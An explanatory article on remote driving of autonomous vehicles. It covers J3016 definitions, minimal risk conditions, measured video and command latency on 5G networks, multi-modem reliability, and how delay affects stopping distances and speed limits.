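# Remote driving of autonomous vehicles: delay, limited context and the minimal risk condition

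## What remote driving, remote assistance and a minimal risk condition are

In remote operation of a road vehicle, a person at a distant desk, the remote operator, either drives the vehicle over a mobile network or helps the vehicle's own software drive it. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks use remote operation when the software meets something it cannot resolve. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, roadworks, in four steps. A driverless car comes to a construction site that its software cannot handle. The car sends a request to a remote operator. The operator guides it past the cones. The link then closes and the software continues alone.

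While the car waits in front of the cones, the remote operator can take a minute or more to study the camera pictures, work out where the temporary lane runs and send an answer. A slow answer only delays the passengers and the traffic behind. Now suppose the car is passing through the site at 30 km/h and a child steps out from behind a digger eight metres ahead. The car covers that distance in about one second, and within that second someone or something has to see the child, decide what to do and apply the brakes. A remote operator who could guide the car past the cones may be unable to react in time.

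SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard known as J3016, divides the effort of driving into three layers. Strategic effort is trip planning. Tactical effort is maneuvering in traffic, such as deciding whether to overtake or how fast to go. Operational effort consists of split-second corrections to steering and speed, including those that avoid a sudden obstacle. Finding a way round the cones is mostly tactical, and braking for the child is operational. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and counts "immediate responsive actions to avoid crashes" among the operational functions.

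Even a fast connection and a skilled remote operator are of little use unless the software detects its own difficulty and asks for help, as it does in the construction-site story. The software has often failed to do so. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June after 13 incidents of this kind (Popa, 2026, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Within days, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

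### The vehicle, the connection and the operator station

Brettin and colleagues, following the roboticist Alan Winfield, divide a teleoperation system into three parts. The vehicle carries the sensors and the actuators that move the steering and brakes. The connection is a radio link, typically over a public 4G or 5G network. The operator station holds the screens and controls. Pictures and status reports travel from the vehicle to the station, and commands or advice travel back. *A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) describes a commercial system from Designated Driver, a company in Portland, Oregon. The station has six screens and video-game controllers, and a communication module can use up to eight mobile networks at once.

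What the vehicle needs depends on what the remote person does. If that person does all the driving, sensors and electronically controllable steering and brakes are enough, but if the person only advises, the vehicle needs software that can drive.

The connection is the hardest of the three parts to make dependable. Engineers can guard against a computer failure by fitting a second computer. A second or third network subscription also helps, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the link still depends on masts and network load, which the vehicle's manufacturer doesn't control. They consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for the safety case to depend on.

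### Who is driving

SAE International bases its definitions on the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire task on a sustained basis.

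In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. That person completes the monitoring and response and, if the vehicle has an ADS, has authority to overrule it on steering and speed. In remote assistance, the person supplies "information or advice" when the ADS cannot manage a situation, and the ADS continues to perform the entire driving task. The advice can be substantial. In one SAE International example, the remote person sends a new path around unannounced roadworks, and the ADS drives it.

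| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking, accelerating | Remote operator | ADS |
| Watching the road and responding | Remote operator, perhaps with automated support | ADS |
| What the person sends | Continuous control inputs | A path, a goal or an answer |
| ADS on board | Optional | Necessary |
| The child behind the digger | Remote operator must react | ADS must react |

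The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than the table suggests. SAE International also gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. Amador and colleagues observe that recognising objects is itself part of the dynamic driving task under the same standard, so the assistant has in effect done some of the driving. Delay does no harm here because the car is standing still, but if the assistant misjudges the bag, the car will move when it shouldn't.

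Industry guidance focuses on who is responsible for safety. AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated-vehicle companies, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded from this that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation and that frequent calls for help are a matter of cost. He saw the danger in a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it", as with Waymo.

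### Stopping when the trip cannot go on

Every ADS short of full automation has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in. An ODD might be freeways in fair weather, or one geofenced city centre at low speed. When the ADS leaves its ODD, or when a failure stops it from driving reliably, a person or a system has to respond. J3016 calls that response the fallback.

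Levels 3 and 4 of the standard's six levels of automation differ in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 ADS relies on a person to take over on request, and SAE International allows that person to be remote. A Level 4 ADS performs the fallback itself. Even at Level 3, the ADS has to respond to the child behind the digger, because it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request.

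At Level 4 the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In a typical case, the ADS detects a fault, switches on the hazard flashers, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Other standards call the driving that gets the car to this state the minimal risk maneuver, but J3016 has no separate entry for it. Brettin and colleagues add a condition that is important for remote operation. A vehicle that simply brakes without analyzing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to stop somewhere sensible.

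Under J3016, a minimal risk condition can be a stop in the current travel path if the failure and the road leave nothing better. The standard distinguishes this from a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its path after the ADS has dropped out, for instance because the backup power also failed. The term also covers the Level 3 case in which the person never responds to the request to intervene. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) likewise describes a "stop-in-path" as a possible result of either. The two stops look identical from the road, but only in the first is a working ADS still there to choose the stop. A designer who promises Level 4 is promising that choice, which a vehicle that can only stop wherever it happens to be does not offer.

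Even so, the definition is lenient, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is the best anyone could expect. If instead a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the ADS can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane is the best the ADS can do, even though the car is mechanically sound and the shoulder is nearby. The critique would call the lane stop the "attainable" condition and the shoulder the "expected" one, and would count the gap between them as a failure of the ADS. Without a minimum standard like this, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, since any system that reliably stops somewhere has reached whatever condition it could. By the same reasoning, a remotely driven car that loses its link beside an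 empty shoulder, and stops in its lane because nothing on board can steer it across, has failed to reach the expected condition.

International rules have not closed this gap. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its regulation on automated driving, No. 185, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. The regulation uses the term "mitigated" risk condition, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a stop in lane as one possible end state in guidance text, along with stops on the shoulder and in the nearest parking spot. In April, SAE had pointed out that the draft did not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached such a condition in one, according to a note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

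### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

A minimal risk condition has the smallest risk available, which may still be large. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a safe state. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a safe state, the system poses no unreasonable risk, which presupposes a threshold that society or a regulator accepts. A minimal risk condition is the state that the safety mechanisms produce, and its risk can exceed that threshold. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the two ideas, while ISO/TR 4804 keeps them separate.

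The taxonomy gives each combination of faults, $f$, a value $o(f)$:

- $o(f) = 1$ if the system is in a safe state and still does its job;
- $o(f) = 0$ if it has stopped doing its job but is in a safe state, which makes it fail-safe;
- $o(f) = -1$ otherwise, which makes it fail-unsafe.

If $f$ is connection loss on a remotely driven car that has no other means of continuing the trip, the value cannot be 1. It is probably 0 if the car stops at the edge of a quiet street, but it may well be $-1$ if the car stops just past a blind bend on a fast road, even though the braking is identical. Stolte and colleagues insist that nobody can judge whether a state is safe without looking at the neighbouring systems, which include the other road users who have to react to the stopped car.

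In their worked example, a system called Safe Halt, the normal driving software keeps an emergency path ready, with a maximum speed for each part of it. If that software fails in a way that would score $-1$ on its own, a separate subsystem follows the stored path and uses independent obstacle detection to avoid collisions. This raises the score for the vehicle as a whole to 0. But the example assumes that the final stopping place has been proven to be a safe state, and they say that proving this for any given ODD still needs further research.

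### The argument for keeping the driving on board

The case against relying on the remote operator has three steps.

1. The remote operator is too late. Pictures take time to reach the desk, the person takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. Together these may use up the one second that the child leaves.
2. The remote operator may be cut off. If the link fails while the person is driving, nobody is driving.
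3. The remote operator knows too little. A driver in the seat feels a burst tyre pull the car to one side; a person at a desk sees a screen, unless the station reproduces the forces.

The conclusion is that the vehicle has to deal with urgent hazards, and reach a stop, by itself.

These premises support different parts of the conclusion, so a critic would have to attack them differently. Lateness matters for urgent hazards, and how much it matters depends on the vehicle's speed and the actual delay; at walking pace in a depot, it may matter very little. Disconnection matters for the stop, and even a link with an excellent average delay can cause this problem by dropping once at the wrong moment. Lack of knowledge would remain a problem on a perfect link, and it counts against remote advice as well as remote steering.

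I think the second premise is the hardest to reject, and it applies even to companies that want a human to do all the driving. Brettin and colleagues report that the British standard BSI Flex 1886 requires some onboard self-driving capability even in vehicles that aren't meant to drive themselves continuously, so that they can safely perform a minimal risk maneuver when the link degrades or fails.

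## Measuring the delay and the reliability of the connection

Two of the three premises in the case for onboard driving are that the remote operator acts too late and may lose the link. Engineers can measure both the delay and the reliability of the link. Total system delay is the sum of two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from an event in front of the vehicle's camera to its appearance on the operator's screen. Command delay is the time from the operator's input to the vehicle's physical response. The total excludes the operator's reaction time, which falls between them.

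### One frame out, one command back

Suppose the child steps out from behind the digger. The camera gathers light for a frame, reads the picture out and passes it to the onboard computer. The computer compresses the picture, since raw video would overload a mobile link, and cuts it into packets. A modem sends the packets by radio to a base station (the uplink). From there they travel over the carrier's cables and the internet to the operator station, where a computer decodes the frame and the monitor shows it at the next refresh.

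The remote operator presses the brake pedal. The station reads the pedal position, packs it into a short message and sends it back over the downlink. The onboard computer translates the message into a command for the brake actuator, which then has to build up force.

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay budget for a research car on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. To measure the delay, the researchers turned the steering wheel at the remote driving station instead of pressing the brake.

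| Step | Mean time (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 | Remainder |
| Frame interval and encoding | 39 | 30 ms interval plus 9 ms measured |
| Network, car to station | 15 | Captured packets |
| Decoding | 10.5 | Measured |
| Wait for the screen to refresh | 8 | Half of a 60 Hz interval |
| **Glass-to-glass latency** | **193** | Measured |
| Reading the wheel position | 5 | Estimated from USB traffic |
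| Preparing the command | 10 | Software loop at 100 Hz |
| Network, station to car | 10 | Captured packets |
| Processing in the car | 10 | Software loop at 100 Hz |
| Steering controller and actuator | 270 | Remainder |
| **Command delay** | **306** | Measured |
| **Total system delay** | **499** | Sum |

The equipment alone uses half of the second that the child leaves, and the person has not yet reacted.

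The two largest entries, for the camera and the actuator, are the least certain because Provost and colleagues could not time either directly. They estimated them by subtracting everything else from the measured totals. The camera figure looks plausible, because a similar camera connected directly to a computer took at least about 100 ms to display a picture. Counting the full 30 ms between frames is probably too much, since an event falls on average halfway through the interval, but any excess lowers the camera estimate by the same amount and leaves the total unchanged.

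A brake command would share the first four steps of the return journey, which take about 35 ms. The 270 ms applies only to this car's steering, so a designer would have to time the brakes separately. The car also stood still throughout, because cables connected the sensors to the recording computers. Tires are harder to turn when a car is standing still, so the actuator may have responded more slowly than it would on the move. A parked car also stays connected to the same base station, so the network probably performed better than it would have for a moving car.

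### How to time the picture and the steering

The simplest way to measure video delay is to film a clock beside its transmitted image. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) put a monitor showing a running clock in front of the car's camera, set the remote station's screen beside it, and filmed both. The difference between the two readings is the glass-to-glass latency. The car was a Kia Soul with a consumer 5G phone as its modem, on a commercial network in Luxembourg's Kirchberg district. The 100 measurements, taken from 90 seconds of film, had a mean of 202 ms and a standard deviation of 32 ms, and ranged from about 150 to over 300 ms.

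The last digits on the clocks were hard to read, and the researchers put the accuracy at only about 50 ms. The method also requires the two screens to be side by side, so the car was presumably parked next to the station. The 202 ms therefore applies to a good, steady connection.

A light and a light sensor measure the delay more precisely than filmed clocks. In the 2026 framework, a small computer in the car switches on an LED in front of the camera, and a second computer at the station records when a phototransistor on the screen detects the light. GPS signals keep the two computers' clocks within about 3 microseconds of each other on average, so the car and the station can be far apart. The error in the measured video delay is about half a millisecond. Provost and colleagues used this method and found a median delay of 190 ms on 5G, close to the result from filmed clocks.

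Timing a command is harder, because the command ends in a mechanical movement. Testouri and colleagues gave each command a timestamp, which the car's software sent back on receipt. The mean round trip over 1,000 commands was 47 ms, with a standard deviation of 10 ms and occasional peaks of 80 or even 120 ms. But the software replies before the steering has moved, so this measurement leaves out the slowest step. When the researchers compared the commanded steering angle with the actual one, they saw lags of up to 750 ms.

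Motion-to-motion measurement includes the missing step. It puts one sensor on the steering wheel at the station and another on the steering wheel in the car, and takes the time between the two movements. In the first version, which Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) presented in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, each wheel carried a magnet that triggered a sensor as it passed. The results were long:

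- With the car parked, the median was 875 ms over Wi-Fi and 931 ms over 5G.
- At about 10 km/h on 5G, it was 768 or 815 ms, depending on how the researchers synchronized the clocks.
- In the two moving tests, 1.4% and 5.4% of the commands took more than a second.

The 2026 version replaced the magnets with gyroscopes, and the median on 5G fell to 311 ms, with the middle half of the readings spanning 49 ms. Most of the drop is probably due to a change in what counts as a response. A gyroscope detects when the wheel starts to turn, whereas a magnet has to reach the sensor, so the result includes any pause in the steering controller along the way. A car that has to swerve needs its wheels to reach a certain angle, so 311 ms is a lower bound on the delay for that manoeuvre.

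### Why a ping understates the total

A ping sends a small packet to a distant computer and times the reply. Testouri and colleagues ran a similar test with a standard network tool and measured a round trip of 28 ms. On the same setup, commands took 47 ms round trip and the picture took 202 ms one way. The network test leaves out the delays from the camera, the encoder, the screen and the steering. A small packet can also get through without waiting where a large video frame has to queue. Latency figures from robotaxi companies likewise mean little unless the company lists the steps they cover.

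In the Luxembourg budget, the two network legs account for about 25 of the 499 ms, so a network with no delay would still leave 474 ms. Switching from 4G to 5G therefore made little difference for the parked car, reducing the median total from 516 to 498 ms. The 5G service was "non-standalone", which means it still relied on the 4G core network.

A test in Modena, Italy, points the same way. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, compared 5G with ITS-G5, a short-range relative of Wi-Fi that connects vehicles to units at the roadside. The test area, MASA, has a dense network of these units, linked by optical fiber. A car drove laps at about 30 km/h and sent every video packet over both systems at once. ITS-G5 delivered the packet first in 96.7% of cases. (The paper's formula has the sign the wrong way round for this, but the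 typical delays, 2–3 ms for ITS-G5 and 18–20 ms for 5G, fit the conclusion.)

The roadside network was several times faster, but it would save only about 16 ms. In the laboratory, the camera, encoder and screen alone took 150–160 ms. Cauchi and colleagues add the two sets of figures to get a total delay of 162–178 ms for the picture. This total is approximate because the laboratory and road tests used different video formats, and it does not include the steering and brakes.

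The larger difference in Modena was in coverage. ITS-G5 delivered nearly every packet along the equipped streets, but delivery stopped abruptly where buildings blocked the signal or there were no more units. 5G covered the whole route, but delivery fell to around 90% in narrow streets and at complex junctions. The 5G map omits some of the worst points, in the south of the route, because the signal there was too poor for the equipment to log.

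### What happens to the link on the move

A moving car gets an uneven connection. Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues (2019) collected data over about 5,200 km of driving for *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*. In his thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, Neumeier (2023) concluded from the German measurements that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the network varied too much to rely on at all times.

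The most detailed study of a city 5G network comes from Minneapolis. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove three loops of 4–6 km about 70 times over six months. They streamed recorded camera and lidar data through phones to a server in the same region, mostly over T-Mobile's network. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

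Their first finding is that the networks had much less capacity for uploads than for downloads. Carriers build their networks for people who download, but a remotely driven car mainly uploads. T-Mobile offered an average of 527 Mbit/s down and 78 Mbit/s up, and the other two carriers had a similar imbalance. That uplink is easily enough for one camera, which needs about 8 Mbit/s, but not for a 64-beam lidar, which needs 277 Mbit/s. Even after the researchers reduced the lidar data to about 51 Mbit/s, the median delay was two seconds.

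The study used a deadline of 100 ms for each video frame, following the industry group 5GAA. The result for cameras depended heavily on how the video was sent.

| Video stream | Frames later than 100 ms |
|---|---|
| Front camera, original feed | 29.2% |
| Front camera, compressed with H.265 | 0.487% |
| Three cameras merged, RTSP streaming | 13% |
| Three cameras merged, WebRTC streaming | 3.64% |

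WebRTC lowers the data rate when it detects congestion, whereas RTSP does not. These tests measure the time from when the frame exists in the car's computer to when the station has decoded it. In the Luxembourg budget, the camera and the screen add another 128 ms, so the remote operator can see an event well over 200 ms after it happens even when the frame meets this deadline.

A late frame also delays the frames behind it. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms. If the network needs 40 ms to send each one, the queuing delay grows by about 200 ms for every second of driving, and the remote operator sees increasingly old images. Fezeu and colleagues observed this build-up with the original camera feed. Compression helps by keeping frames small enough to clear the queue, but it reduces picture quality.

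A handover, in which the modem moves from one base station to the next, nearly doubled the network's part of the delay, from 48 to 89 ms on average. The connection was usually slightly better afterwards. "Ping-pong" handovers, in which the modem switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, were more troublesome. They raised the delay by 56–85% and tended to happen when the car was turning. At one point in the three-camera test, the capacity collapsed around several handovers and the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds. Such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. University of Minnesota CTS's *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles*, a plain-language account of the project, adds that the delay increased at higher speeds, even with a single camera.

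Weak signals also increased the delay. When the three-camera stream was filling the uplink, the delay averaged 400 ms in good radio conditions and 770 ms in poor ones. Automatic adjustment of the data rate was too slow to prevent such delays. In one drive, the available capacity fell within milliseconds, but WebRTC took about ten seconds to cut its data rate.

Some congestion comes from the fleet's own vehicles. Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles send full lidar streams at the same time. Each got about half the radio resources, and the median delay more than doubled. The test was deliberately harsh, since even one such stream exceeds the uplink's capacity. But a closed road that stops a dozen robotaxis on the same street could cause milder congestion, because they would all need help and send video through the same few masts at once.

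The downlink did much better. Commands took a median of 17 ms to reach the car, though only 64% arrived within the 20 ms that 5GAA asks for.

Packet loss and jitter, the variation in delay, damage the picture even when the average delay is short. A 4 Mbit/s stream at 30 frames per second needs about 12 packets per frame. If the network loses one packet in a thousand at random, $0.999^{12} \approx 98.8\%$ of frames arrive complete and about 20 a minute are damaged. Real losses come in bursts, so they damage fewer frames but freeze the picture for longer. A station can hide jitter by holding each frame briefly and releasing them at an even pace, but this also delays the frames that arrived on time.

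The tests in Minneapolis and Modena suggest that connection problems are concentrated at certain points along a route. In one city the troublesome handovers clustered at turns, and in the other 5G delivery fell at complex junctions. Cars also meet pedestrians and crossing traffic at these places. If this pattern is general, the link is more likely to be poor when a hazard appears than on average over the whole route.

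### Why the slowest one per cent matters

Engineers report delay in percentiles because the mean can hide rare long delays. The 99th percentile is the delay that only the slowest 1% of frames or packets exceed. If 99 of every 100 frames take 50 ms and the last one takes two seconds, the mean is about 70 ms, which looks excellent. But at 30 frames per second, 18 frames a minute would take two seconds.

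Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues measured these percentiles in and around Aalborg, Denmark (*Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, 2026). Their car had two modems, each on a different carrier, and sent 4 Mbit/s over each, roughly the rate of one high-definition camera stream. The table shows uplink delays in milliseconds. "Lost" means the packet at that percentile had not arrived after ten seconds.

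| Route | Carrier 1, 95th | Carrier 1, 99th | Carrier 2, 95th | Carrier 2, 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 214 | 275 | 26 | 111 |
| Suburban | 169 | 594 | 115 | 246 |
| Rural | 1,332 | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Carrier 2 was clearly the better choice in the city but performed badly in the countryside, where 46% of its packets took longer than 800 ms or never arrived. A company that chose its carrier based on city tests would have picked the wrong one for the rural road.

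The cause was mostly the modem's limited power. As the car moves away from a mast, the modem transmits more strongly, up to a fixed maximum. Beyond that point, packets fail and the modem has to resend them. A mast can transmit with more power, so downlink delays were far lower, with 99th percentiles of 50 and 133 ms on the same rural road. A remote operator there could still have sent commands to the car while the video from it was frozen.

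Sending less data reduces the delay, but the remote operator would see a coarser picture. When Alvarez-Merino and colleagues repeated the rural route on another day, the 99th percentile of the delay on Carrier 1 was 1,952 ms at 4 Mbit/s and 105 ms at 1 Mbit/s.

Carriers and suppliers often state reliability as availability, the fraction of time $A$ for which a link works. The time lost per hour is

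$$\text{seconds lost per hour} = 3600 \times (1 - A).$$

A connection with 99% availability is unavailable for 36 seconds an hour, compared with 3.6 seconds at 99.9% and 0.36 seconds at 99.99%. In the best camera result from Minneapolis, 0.487% of frames were late. At that rate, the remote operator would spend about 17.5 seconds of every hour looking at late frames.

Availability doesn't measure how long each gap lasts. At 99.9% availability, the 3.6 seconds of downtime per hour could be 36 gaps of a tenth of a second, which a remote operator might barely notice, or a single gap in which a car at 30 km/h travels 30 metres without a driver. A useful specification needs to limit the longest gap. It also needs to define "works", because a link that delivers every packet after two seconds is available by the carrier's definition but useless for steering.

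### What a second modem gains

If one link fails, a second may still work, but how much it helps depends on how the car uses it. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues used the delays recorded in the second rural campaign to calculate how several strategies would have performed at 4 Mbit/s.

| Strategy | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Later than 800 ms or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier 1 only | 283 | 1,952 | 2.8% |
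| Carrier 2 only | 1,941 | Lost | 8.8% |
| Split the stream between them | 221 | Lost | 2.7% |
| Switch when Carrier 1 is slow | 152 | 1,099 | 1.4% |
| Duplicate when Carrier 1 is weak or slow | 63 | 191 | 0.005% |
| Duplicate every packet | 53 | 185 | 0.004% |

Splitting the stream is a poor idea because the picture then depends on both links. Switching is better, but the car has to detect the problem first, and it may move to a worse link. When signal strength alone triggered the switch away from Carrier 1, the 99th percentile rose to 2,497 ms. Duplication avoids choosing between links by using whichever copy arrives first. Duplicating only at difficult moments worked almost as well as duplicating everything and added 23% to the traffic instead of 100%.

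Fezeu and colleagues tried switching between T-Mobile and Verizon in Minneapolis. In the example they show, the delay stayed below 100 ms except when capacity fell suddenly, which was also the weakness in Denmark.

The gain from duplication is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests, because the calculation uses only about 15 minutes of packets from one road. The researchers give a 99% confidence interval of 251–321 ms for the 95th percentile on Carrier 1, but on the earlier day the same carrier, route and data rate had produced 1,332 ms. Their interval treats hundreds of thousands of packets as independent, although a single bad stretch of road can delay thousands of them together. For estimating the slowest 1%, driving on many days matters more than collecting many packets.

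Even in this favorable run, both links were slower than 150 ms at the same time for 1.6% of the packets, or nearly a minute per hour. Carrier 1 was slow for 8.4% of the packets and Carrier 2 for 15.3%. If the two had been independent, both would have been slow for $0.084 \times 0.153 \approx 1.3\%$ of the packets. The measured 1.6% is somewhat higher, as expected when carriers share infrastructure. About 45% of the antenna sites in Aalborg municipality serve both carriers, and on the rural route every Carrier 2 base station the car used was at a site shared with Carrier 1.

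An ordinary day's driving cannot show how bad this dependence might become. If a mast serving both carriers loses power, or someone cuts a cable that both use, the two modems fail together. A football crowd may also fill both networks at once. Multiplying the two links' failure probabilities makes the pair look very reliable, but it assumes that such shared failures don't happen, and the company bought the second modem to protect against them. This supports the view of Brettin and colleagues that a safety case can hardly depend on a guaranteed connection. Measuring a route before opening it to service can find permanent weak spots but can't predict later failures such as power cuts.

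A satellite link removes some of the shared causes, because its access network doesn't use local masts. In *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025) drove around Copenhagen with two cellular carriers and two satellite services, Starlink and OneWeb. Combining satellite and cellular links improved coverage and reliability. But satellite links need a view of the sky, and four- and five-storey buildings block much of it in the city, as do trees in the forest to the north-east. In the urban area, each satellite service alone was out for roughly 12–21% of the time. Using both reduced this to 2%, which is still 72 seconds in an hour of driving.

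## Calculating stopping distance, speed limits and steering stability under delay

A car keeps moving at its original speed until a braking command takes effect, so delay lengthens the stopping distance. Delay also makes steering corrections arrive late, which can cause the car to weave.

### Stopping distance

Let $v$ be the speed, $\tau$ the total system delay, $t_r$ the driver's reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. The stopping distance is

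$$d = v(\tau + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance, which is the average speed while braking, $v/2$, multiplied by the $v/a$ seconds the vehicle takes to stop at a constant deceleration $a$.

If a driver on board a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 6.5 m/s², the car travels 20.8 m during the reaction and 14.8 m during braking, a total of about 35.7 m (summed before rounding). With the same reaction time and braking, half a second of delay for a remote driver adds 6.9 m, so the car stops after 42.6 m.

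Half a second matches the Luxembourg total, but it may overstate the delay that remote operation adds. About 270 ms of that total came from the steering actuator, and brakes also need time to build up force when the driver is on board. If the brakes take equally long in both cases, remote operation adds only the remaining 230 ms or so, which is 3.2 m at this speed.

The reaction time is also debatable. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a comparison of racing drivers and automated racing cars, gives 600–700 ms as typical on the road. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a model of a "competent and careful" driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. That driver would stop from 50 km/h in 32.7 m. A quicker reaction shortens the stopping distance both with and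 without the delay, but the 6.9 m difference remains because it depends only on speed and delay.

### What the missing seven metres mean

Suppose an obstacle appears 35.7 m ahead, so that the driver on board just stops in time. The remote driver needs $v\tau$ more metres than there are. A braking car that is $x$ metres short of stopping is still moving at $\sqrt{2ax}$, so it hits the obstacle at

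$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{2av\tau}.$$

With half a second of delay, the impact speed is 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. A car sheds most of its speed in the last few metres of braking, so losing 7 m out of 43 leaves it with two thirds of its original speed. For the same reason, halving the delay with a better network lowers the impact speed by only 29%, and even the lower figure of 230 ms gives an impact at 23 km/h.

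The formula holds only if braking starts before the car reaches the obstacle. The extra distance $v\tau$ must therefore be shorter than the braking distance, or $\tau < v/2a$. At 50 km/h the limit is 1.07 seconds. With a longer delay, the car reaches the obstacle at the full 50 km/h, but the formula gives a higher speed, which is impossible.

At 10 mph (16 km/h) the limit falls to 0.34 seconds, so half a second of delay exceeds it. The driver on board stops in 8.2 m and the remote driver in 10.5 m. The difference of 2.2 m is longer than the braking distance of 1.5 m, so the remote driver reaches the obstacle before braking and hits it at the full 10 mph. The collision is still much milder than at 50 km/h, because the car carries about a tenth of the energy. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports that Cummings and colleagues would restrict remote takeovers of moving vehicles to speeds below 10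 mph.

### The highest speed for a given clear distance

A remote driver can also use the equation in reverse. If the road is clear for a distance $D$, and $T = \tau + t_r$ is the whole time before braking, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

$$v_{\max} = -aT + \sqrt{a^2T^2 + 2aD}.$$

The table gives this speed in km/h for braking at 6.5 m/s².

| Clear distance | Driver on board, $T$ = 1.5 s | Remote, 0.5 s delay | Remote, 1 s delay |
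|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| 20 m | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| 35.7 m | 50 | 44 | 39 |
| 80 m | 86 | 78 | 72 |

By this calculation, half a second of delay requires a modest reduction in speed. A remote driver who sees 35.7 m of clear road can stop as safely from 44 km/h as a driver on board can from 50 km/h.

Neumeier and his supervisor Christian Facchi built a driving rule on this idea in *Towards a Driver Support System for Teleoperated Driving* (2019). Their rule sets the speed by requiring the delayed car to stop within the distance an undelayed car would need from its normal speed $v_0$:

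$$v = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + v_0^2}.$$

The rule leaves out reaction time on the grounds that it is the same for both drivers. But a slower car covers less ground during that time, so the rule errs on the safe side, requiring a larger speed reduction than necessary. In the example above, it gives 40 km/h instead of 44.

Bends need a separate speed limit because a late steering command takes effect further into the curve, and the car must then turn more tightly. Neumeier and Facchi shift the start of the bend by the distance covered during the delay, calculate the tighter radius $r$, and limit the sideways acceleration $v^2/r$. They set the maximum at 0.3 m/s², which would limit a car to 14 km/h on a bend of 50 m radius. They presumably meant 0.3 g, which is about ten times as much. The car may drive at the lower of the bend speed and the stopping speed. The driver also has to keep a time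 gap to the vehicle ahead that includes the delay.

The other half of the proposal selects streets for remote driving. Vehicles measure the network as they drive and share the results with a central service, which sorts them by hour and by whether it is a working day or a holiday. A street is open to remote driving if the network is likely to provide at least 3 Mbit/s upload, at least 0.25 Mbit/s download and a latency of at most 300 ms. The planner finds several fast or short routes over the open streets and picks the one with the best network. The system keeps the delay steady by buffering data, with an allowance for jitter, compression and lost packets.

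For a route through Ingolstadt, they assumed a total delay of 200 ms and calculated that the average speed would fall from 44.7 to about 42 km/h. The loss is small because the assumed delay is short. With the Luxembourg delay of half a second, their stopping formula gives 38 km/h. They also assumed a car can change speed instantly and did not test the rule on the road.

A sudden rise in delay, like the jump to four seconds in Minneapolis, is harder for the rule to handle. A car driving at the right speed for a short delay is then going too fast, and the remote driver's command to slow down has to travel over the same failing system. Neumeier and Facchi suggest a triggered safety stop for such cases. The vehicle itself has to trigger the stop, and the speed limit is also more dependable if the vehicle enforces it.

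### Why delayed steering makes a car weave

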